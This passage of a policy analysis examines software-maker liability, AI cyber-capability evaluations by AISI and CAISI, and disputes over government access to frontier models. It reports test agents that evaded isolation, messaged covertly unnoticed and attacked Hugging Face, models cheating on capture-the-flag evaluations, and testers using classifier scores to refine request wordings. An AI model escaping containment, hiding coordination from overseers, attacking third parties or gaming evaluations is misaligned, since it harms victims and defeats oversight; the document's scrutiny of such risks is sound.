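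The reporting system may also struggle with a large rise in attacks. ENISA's site launched without a way for makers' own software to submit reports, so makers have to enter each notification by hand, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Many makers may not even know that they have to report. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organisations in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, though Greenbone sells vulnerability management products and so has an interest in alarming software makers.

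### Who should pay for a breach

A reporting duty doesn't compensate anyone. If makers had to pay for some of the damage their insecure products cause, they would have a financial reason to prevent it. On 28 October 2026 the British government promised in its budget to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". The promise takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document, but Martin describes it as the first formal pledge by a British government to examine the question. Ministers haven't said which department will run the consultation, or whether they want to let customers sue, give makers new legal duties, or do both.

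The NCSC had been pushing for change for years when, in November 2025, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee listed the lack of liability for software makers among the most pressing threats to Britain's economic and national security. The committee wanted ministers to make the voluntary software code legally binding and penalise makers that fail to comply. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does neither. The government has also budgeted £70 million for an NCSC centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy, so taxpayers will pay for some of the searching that makers could have done.

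EU law already goes further on compensation. A revised product liability directive, which member states had to adopt by December 2026, extends strict liability to software, including defects caused by missing security updates. Under strict liability, a claimant has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers only individuals, for injury and for damage to their private property or data, so a carmaker that lost a month's production because of flawed software couldn't use the directive to recover the money.

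Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also doesn't let businesses claim for lost profits. In October the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed extending the Act's definition of a product to software and AI systems. Parliament wrote the Act for physical goods, so the change would settle whether it covers software and AI, but wouldn't by itself let businesses claim for lost profits. The government would have to go further in its own consultation if it wants to shift the cost of attacks like the one on Jaguar Land Rover.

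American proposals for software liability stalled for years because people couldn't agree on the standard of care makers should meet. A rule that made them pay for every flaw would punish careful makers too. OpenBSD's developers are known for their attention to security, and they still missed a flaw for 27 years. A fairer rule would make a company liable for avoidable failures, such as shipping every device with the same password or leaving a reported flaw unfixed for a year.

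AI could change which software flaws count as avoidable. When finding an obscure flaw took a skilled researcher several months, a maker that missed one could reasonably say it had done its best. If a search with a model costs a few thousand pounds, a court might ask why the maker didn't run one before selling the product. Cheap searches therefore strengthen the argument for liability, though more for a large software company than for a small one that has nobody to check the results.

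The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against liability for software makers and argues that it would stifle innovation. Makers would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, and small ones might struggle to get insurance. But customers already pay for insecure software through urgent patching and recovery from attacks. Liability would at least reward makers with fewer breaches to pay for, because they could charge less. British ministers may also face pressure from the United States, where the largest software companies are based.

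### Restricting access to AI models

AI developers decide when a new tool for finding flaws in other companies' software becomes available and who gets it first, even though they didn't write those flaws. This is the main reason to give them duties of their own. So far, their limits on access have been mostly voluntary.

In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to selected software makers, which use it to find and patch flaws in their own products. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in May, software makers were using Mythos Preview and an OpenAI model to fix products while neither model was available to the public. The developer may later release a public version that refuses dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

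Vetted access helps people whose legitimate work those refusals would block. A security researcher testing her employer's network may ask a model the same questions as a criminal, so a model that refuses the criminal will often refuse her too. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, people and companies that verify their identity can get a model that refuses less of this work. But someone at a vetted company may still misuse the model or let an intruder into the account. In *The waitlist is not the control*, Kale (2026) argues that a developer's decision to admit a customer doesn't make that customer ready to use the model, and that businesses need guardrails of their own.

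A developer can loosen a voluntary restriction at any time, and may feel pressure to do so when a competitor releases something similar. Some laws now limit that freedom. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state. The Act defines catastrophic risks as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, so most attacks on individual companies would fall well below its threshold.

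The EU's AI Act applies more broadly. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include help with cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Neither law sets a level of hacking ability at which a developer must withhold a model. Britain has no equivalent law, and Trump's executive order relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

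### When the developers' own agents attacked

Until the summer, the debate about AI developers mostly concerned what other people might do with their models. In July, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate through a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic checked its own tests afterwards and found comparable incidents, according to Mondaq.

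The developers were running these agents themselves, and no criminal had bought or stolen the models. The developers had chosen the tests and were responsible for keeping the agents isolated, so they could have prevented the attacks more easily than the victims could. Responsibility is also easier to assign in such a case than when a criminal uses a public model and a court has to decide how much blame belongs to the developer.

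Staged release and vetted access wouldn't have prevented these incidents, because they only control what customers can do. Developers also need to contain their own agents and monitor them during tests, much as governments tell other companies to do with AI. In Parliament, Lord Tarassenko cited the attack when he proposed three amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on legal powers for the AI Security Institute.

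Strict rules on testing could make it harder to find out what models can do. Developers and governments learn this by letting models attempt realistic attacks, and a developer that feared heavy penalties might run fewer tests or make them less realistic. A duty to isolate the agents properly and report any escape would be easier to defend than a penalty for testing them.

Around 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have signed an open letter warning that AI-run attacks will become more widespread within months and that existing approaches to cyber security need strengthening. They may well be right, but several of them also build AI models or sell the software that others will have to protect.

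### Open source, slow updates and open models

Open-source developers objected to early versions of the Cyber Resilience Act, partly because volunteers who give their code away can't afford lawyers or fines. European lawmakers reached a compromise in November 2023, which ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act* called a reprieve. The European Commission says the Act doesn't cover open-source software that its makers don't earn money from, or people who contribute code to someone else's project. Stewards, the organisations that give such projects sustained support, will have some duties but can't be fined.

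These exemptions answer most of the objection, but somebody still has to fix free code such as FFmpeg. From December 2027, a company that sells a product containing an open-source component will have to tell the maintainers about any flaw it finds in the component and share its fix if it has written one. This puts the burden on the companies that profit from the code. It could also bring volunteers more reports than they can handle, unless the companies include fixes.

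Another objection is that a patch protects nobody until users install it. The NCSC warns that delays in applying fixes could greatly increase the risk of a breach while models are revealing so many flaws, as The Record reported. Makers can shorten the delay by automating updates, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require new products to install security updates automatically by default where practical, with an opt-out for users. Automatic updates suit phones and browsers better than hospital scanners or factory controllers, where someone has to choose a safe time to restart the machine. Users will therefore keep some responsibility for patching, whatever the law requires of makers. The objection applies much less to secure design, because it reduces the number of flaws that need patching.

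Restrictions on AI models don't stay effective for as long. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could build complete exploits about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A developer can close a customer's account but can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. A law could penalise the company that released the model, but it would be hard to enforce if the company did no business in the country that passed it.

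Five months is still useful to a maker that can find its flaws quickly and update its customers automatically, as Mozilla can. It helps much less with industrial equipment that owners patch once a year. The case for duties on software makers is therefore stronger than the case for relying on restricted access, because removing a flaw from a product protects its users whichever model an attacker has.

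## What the AI safety institutes' tests show, and how well they support the warnings

In their April 2026 warning to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis described AISI's work as an "independently verified, robust assessment of current capabilities". Few companies could check it themselves, because they would need the model, a network to attack and people able to judge the results. But AISI has published a good deal about its methods and their weaknesses, so outsiders can compare what it measured with what ministers said about it.

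AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, then gave models hacking exercises, and now also has them attack simulated company networks. It has had to keep making the tests harder. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

### Graded tasks

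AISI's hacking exercises are capture-the-flag challenges. A tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, where an outsider shouldn't be able to reach it, and the model has to exploit a weakness in the system to get it. Marking is easy because the tester only has to check whether the model produced the right text. AISI has 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover skills such as attacking websites and working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

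AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4% on expert tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. AISI's two accounts give scores for Mythos Preview that differ by more than this 2.8-point gap, so these tasks can't show which model is better. Both scored well above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4, which got 52.4%. The easier apprentice challenges separate the models even less. Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of them, but UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that several rivals scored about the same.

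Models sometimes get the answer to a hacking challenge without doing the hacking. CAISI reviewed its own tests on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges, and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had got the answer online and one in which o3 had. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore have to read what a model did before they can trust its score.

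### How fast the models are improving

A success rate depends on which tasks the testers chose, so it's a poor measure of the pace of progress. AISI instead tracks progress with the cyber time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated rate of success. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

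The method is best known from METR, a research non-profit that applies it to software engineering. Models usually do better on tasks that people finish quickly. Researchers fit a curve to a model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the task length, or time horizon, at which that chance is 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI would therefore expect the model to succeed about four times in five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the ones in its tests. An attacker who can keep trying may accept a lower success rate, which makes the horizon longer.

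AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizon of the best model at each date. If the horizon is *H* now and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). The table shows how a horizon that starts at 16 minutes would grow.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours |
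| 4 months | 128 minutes | 17 hours |

These calculations assume that the trend continues, and AISI says its curve is not a prediction. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

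Part of the difficulty is that the tasks have become too easy. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If a model never fails, testers can't find the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, so the upper range of AISI's estimates for the newest models is very wide. Other tests have the same problem. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to stay challenging for years now last only months.

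AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but it makes the newest models look less capable than they are. Without the limit, GPT-5.5 solved all six of the longest tasks, and overall success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, made a separate estimate from 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus used a 50% success rate, so its horizons aren't directly comparable with AISI's, but both groups found that progress had sped up. Lyptus also found that raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased the horizon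 of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's doubling rate, an increase that large would take about ten months.

### Where the ministers got four months

The ministers wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously", and attributed this to AISI. The eight-month figure matches AISI's November estimate. DSIT published that estimate in December, describing it as the doubling time for the duration of "some cyber tasks" that AI systems can complete without human direction.

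The 4-month figure is harder to trace, and nothing that AISI or the ministers have published settles where it came from. AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months would normally round to 5. The closest match is AISI's calculation from METR's results, which gives 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it. But METR's tasks are in software engineering, and AISI published the calculation in May, after the letter. The ministers may have seen an unpublished estimate that included Mythos Preview, or someone may have dropped the decimal from 4.7.

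The ministers' doubling time of 4 months is modestly shorter than AISI's estimate of 4.7 months. Over a year, the first multiplies the horizon by 8 and the second by about 6. The next two models exceeded the 4.7-month trend, so the ministers' number may have been closer to the actual pace.

The wording is a bigger problem. AISI measured the length of certain hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time within a token limit, but the ministers called this "capabilities". The measurement doesn't show that models become twice as dangerous every four months or that companies should expect twice as many attacks, though a reader could take the ministers' wording to mean either. If the task length for a model grows from 8 minutes to 16, it might not get into any more companies, or it might get into many more if a common type of attack requires 16 minutes.

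"Previously" is misleading too. AISI's February estimate covers the period since late 2024, which includes many of the months covered by the November estimate. Some of the fall from 8 to 4.7 may therefore come from AISI revising its view of those months as it tested more models. AISI believes progress has sped up, and its evidence supports this, but the rate of progress did not switch from one figure to the other between November and February.

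The ministers could have avoided most of this with a sentence not much longer, saying that the length of hacking task AI completes in AISI's tests was doubling about every five months, down from an earlier estimate of eight. A director who took the published sentence literally would have correctly understood that the models were improving fast, but misunderstood what AISI had measured.

### Attacks on simulated networks

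Short tasks test one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company usually requires many steps across several machines. AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The best known is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

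A model has to be very reliable to complete all 32 steps. If it had a 96% chance of passing each step and couldn't recover from a failure, it would finish 27% of the time. With a 98% chance at each step, it would finish 52% of the time. Real models can go back and try something else, but this calculation shows how a small improvement in skill can produce a large increase in completed attacks.

The table gives results from AISI's tests in April and May and from its joint test with CAISI in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the July test. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from Chinese developers.

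| Reported in 2026 | Model | Attempts that completed The Last Ones | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| May | Later version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Not given | 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July | Most capable American models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

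Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. AISI at first credited GPT-5.5 with two completed attempts, according to Digital Watch, and later with three. Even Mythos Preview's rise from three to six could be partly luck. AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to pass through first. The later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Both versions had the same name, so the abilities of a model companies have read about can change without a new launch.

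AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the ranges, 40 times the limit it used to measure its time horizon. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time AISI multiplied the token limit by a given factor, performance improved by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models also did more with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, the oldest model completed an average of 1.7 steps and the newest 9.8. An attacker who can use more tokens than AISI did should therefore expect to get further.

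The ranges were easier than a real company's network in other respects. Nobody was defending them, they had no defensive tools, and AISI had deliberately left a route through The Last Ones for the model to find. An intruder who probes every machine on a real network may set off an alert and get locked out, but the model did not face that risk on the ranges. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

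### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges with help from the NCSC. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI gave it stronger security and left no deliberate route in. The network has separately administered sections for office work, management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators' most sensitive work.

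The models began with a connection to the network but no login. AISI asked them to obtain the research section administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, without telling them how. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed theories about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

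GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault cut short one other GPT-6 Astra attempt. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168 per success, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

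AISI had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

However, a misconfigured router gave the models help that AISI hadn't intended. It let them pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. The test therefore shows what a model can do once it has been given access to a network, but gives little evidence of whether it could break in by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the router can't explain the difference between the models. AISI had also cut off internet access, so the models couldn't have looked up a solution.

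The simulation also lacked some protections. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work properly in the simulation. This matters because the test was about obtaining an administrator's password hash. The machines lacked updates issued since September 2026. The models also ran without the safeguards that would normally make them refuse this kind of work.

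According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI told readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That reasonably describes the models' abilities, because better tools, more computing power or a human guide could improve their performance. But a smaller share of attacks might succeed against real companies, where security staff who noticed an attack in its second hour could end it long before the fifteenth.

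Many companies are also easier targets than Zero Energy, because they have forgotten servers, old software and careless users, none of which AISI included in its simulation. Others use cloud services, which the range didn't include. These differences work in opposite directions, so 12 successes out of 12 don't show what percentage of companies are at risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reported that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help.

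Haigh described AISI's findings more accurately than the ministers had in April. He told companies what the test had left out and still gave them a reason to act. He advised them to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours rather than days.

The result also gives some outside support to OpenAI's assessment of its own model. OpenAI treats a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second ability, though on a simulated target. It provides much less evidence of the first, since AISI attacked one small network and no real critical systems.

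### CAISI's tests and the gap to open models

CAISI, the American institute, has focused on how far Chinese models trail American ones. This matters to companies because many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later judged that GLM-5.2, when released, probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model.

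CAISI compares models by combining their results from many tests, using a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. The method estimates how hard each task is and how able each model is at the same time, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that others fail. Each extra 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher.

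In July CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, before its planned open-weight release. Besides The Last Ones, they used ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Models get credit for each stage they reach, such as crashing the program or changing its memory. The final stage is running any code the attacker wants. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

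Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. A model can evidently take over a weakly defended network without being able to write a full exploit for a modern browser. Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting either task. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the comparison, so the gap between those models and Kimi K3 shows a difference in capability rather than in what the public could get the models to do.

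The institutes agree on which models are strongest, though they share some of the evidence. They differ more on how far open models lag. AISI found that recent open models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on the ranges. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months. CAISI estimated eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its estimate also covers subjects such as mathematics and science, so it doesn't directly contradict the others.

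On any of these estimates, companies have less than a year before models with abilities similar to those of today's restricted models are available to download. Using a lag of four to six months, Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

### Whether the warnings relied on Anthropic's publicity

Sceptics thought governments had taken Anthropic's marketing too seriously. The company benefits when people believe its model is exceptionally powerful, and in April outsiders could check very few of the flaws it claimed to have found. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well in several tests, and its launch caused no cyber catastrophe.

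Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Experts and AI tools had already searched its code many times before Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. The startup AISLE also claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This evidence is weaker if someone had already directed the models to the right code, because much of the work is knowing where to look.

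*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, combined public results from about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some of the scores came from the models' developers, so the analysis isn't fully independent, but it also includes results from AISI's cyber ranges and ExploitBench.

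Epoch AI also explains why people reached such different conclusions. Some early comparisons used a weaker, preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would hardly show.

The evidence for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing's credits had just paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. That still saves defenders time checking reports.

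The sceptics were therefore partly right about Anthropic's announcement, but their criticism weakens the government's warning less. Kendall and Jarvis relied on AISI's finding that the model was much better at attacking, and didn't repeat the company's count of thousands of flaws. AISI measured this on its own range, where Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and the next best model 16. AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which is a fair reason to scrutinise its work. But it designed the range itself and published the model's failure on Cooling Tower as well as its success.

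GPT-5.5's quick arrival further weakens the sceptics' case. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. If a competitor could come close within weeks, Anthropic's model was less special than the company had implied, and companies had less time to prepare. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI saw the result as part of a general trend in which hacking ability is a by-product of improvements in programming and autonomy. The absence of a catastrophe proves little, because OpenAI restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities.

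AISI's forecasts have been too low. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of its trend estimates, and a model solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. If AISI had simply been repeating the developers' claims, its forecasts would probably have been too high.

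## How the institutes get access to models, and what happened when it was withheld

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it, because no British law requires it to. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making such tests compulsory, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that AISI tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. He said it had tested over 30 models since November 2023, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records.

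### Testing by agreement

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, written when AISI still had that name, argued that government should run these tests because developers' own safety research has no common standard of quality, and because tests related to national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments have. The NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, has since helped AISI build its harder cyber ranges.

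Developers who cooperate provide more than the model. AISI has credited Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company also gave government testers the scores from its classifiers, the programs that judge whether to block a request. Suppose a tester words a request for attack code in five ways and the model refuses them all. If the scores show that the third version nearly got through, she can work on that one. The developer can then fix the weakness before a criminal finds it, so it has a reason to cooperate even when no law requires it.

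The public learns much less. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan answered that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI publishes some results, and it released those for Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. But when AISI publishes nothing about a model, companies can't tell whether it found nothing worrying, kept its findings private or never received the model.

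Until last autumn AISI had unusually good access to models. It was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had also received Claude Fable before its release.

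### American control over who gets a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The order showed that the US government could cut off British users within hours, whatever the developer wanted.

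The Trump administration also began to intervene before models came out. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first, according to an unnamed source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first such request to an American AI company. Trump's executive order of the same month includes a voluntary process that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

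Sources disagree about how voluntary the process is. In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the government would have to approve the lists of partners who get early access, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the administration has kept the framework secret and that groups from both left and right have asked for it to be published.

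### The Mythos 5.1 refusal

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials told the newspaper they feared American companies were becoming more protectionist.

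Anthropic's announcement and a letter from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirm the main facts first-hand. Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to widen access (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). De Zoete's letter was to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, who had complained on 7 September that his committee had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

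According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". AISI was therefore not the only body without access. He also noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and argued that its relationships with developers let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint.

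This argument has some merit. Competing developers often reach similar abilities at about the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the spring, so AISI could use GPT-6 Astra to roughly estimate how well Mythos 5.1 would attack a network. But AISI can't learn about one company's safeguards by testing another company's model. Anthropic had relaxed the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for its approved partners, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI therefore had good reason to test what an intruder could do with a partner's account.

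### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Politico cited two unnamed people. One of them, a senior official, said the White House made the request because the companies are American, and that the administration had treated every new frontier model this way. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment.

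The official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. This is reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software is safer if few people have it until those flaws are fixed. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and the British government would have to wait for access while the Americans secured their own systems.

According to Politico, the request would delay AISI's tests rather than prevent them, but the delay could use up all the time before release. If a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before launch and the review takes 20 days, AISI has 10 days left. If the review takes all 30, AISI gets the model on launch day at the earliest. AISI can test the public version after launch, but public versions refuse much of the hacking it wants to measure, so it would still need the developer's help.

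The request may explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the company hasn't confirmed this. If the policy covered every new frontier model, American officials must have finished with GPT-6 Astra in time for AISI to test it before its release on 3 September.

### What changed in October

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", Google's newest model. The Cabinet Office said this followed work with developers and the US government. In his speech Narayan said ministers had spent several weeks trying to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

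LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that the White House had reversed a "ban" after Narayan lobbied against it. LBC took this from The Telegraph. As The Indian Express pointed out, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to models in general, so they haven't confirmed that anyone restored it.

Gemini 4 Argon doesn't settle the matter, because Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, are better evidence that it can still get OpenAI's newest models. Neither shows whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2. Narayan didn't present the outcome as permanent, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

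### Advising companies about a model nobody in government has tested

In April, Kendall and Jarvis could base their warning on AISI's own tests. Without access to the model, they would have had to wait or repeat the claims of Anthropic, which had a product to sell. Repeating those claims would have greatly strengthened sceptics' argument that the warning was based on Anthropic's publicity.

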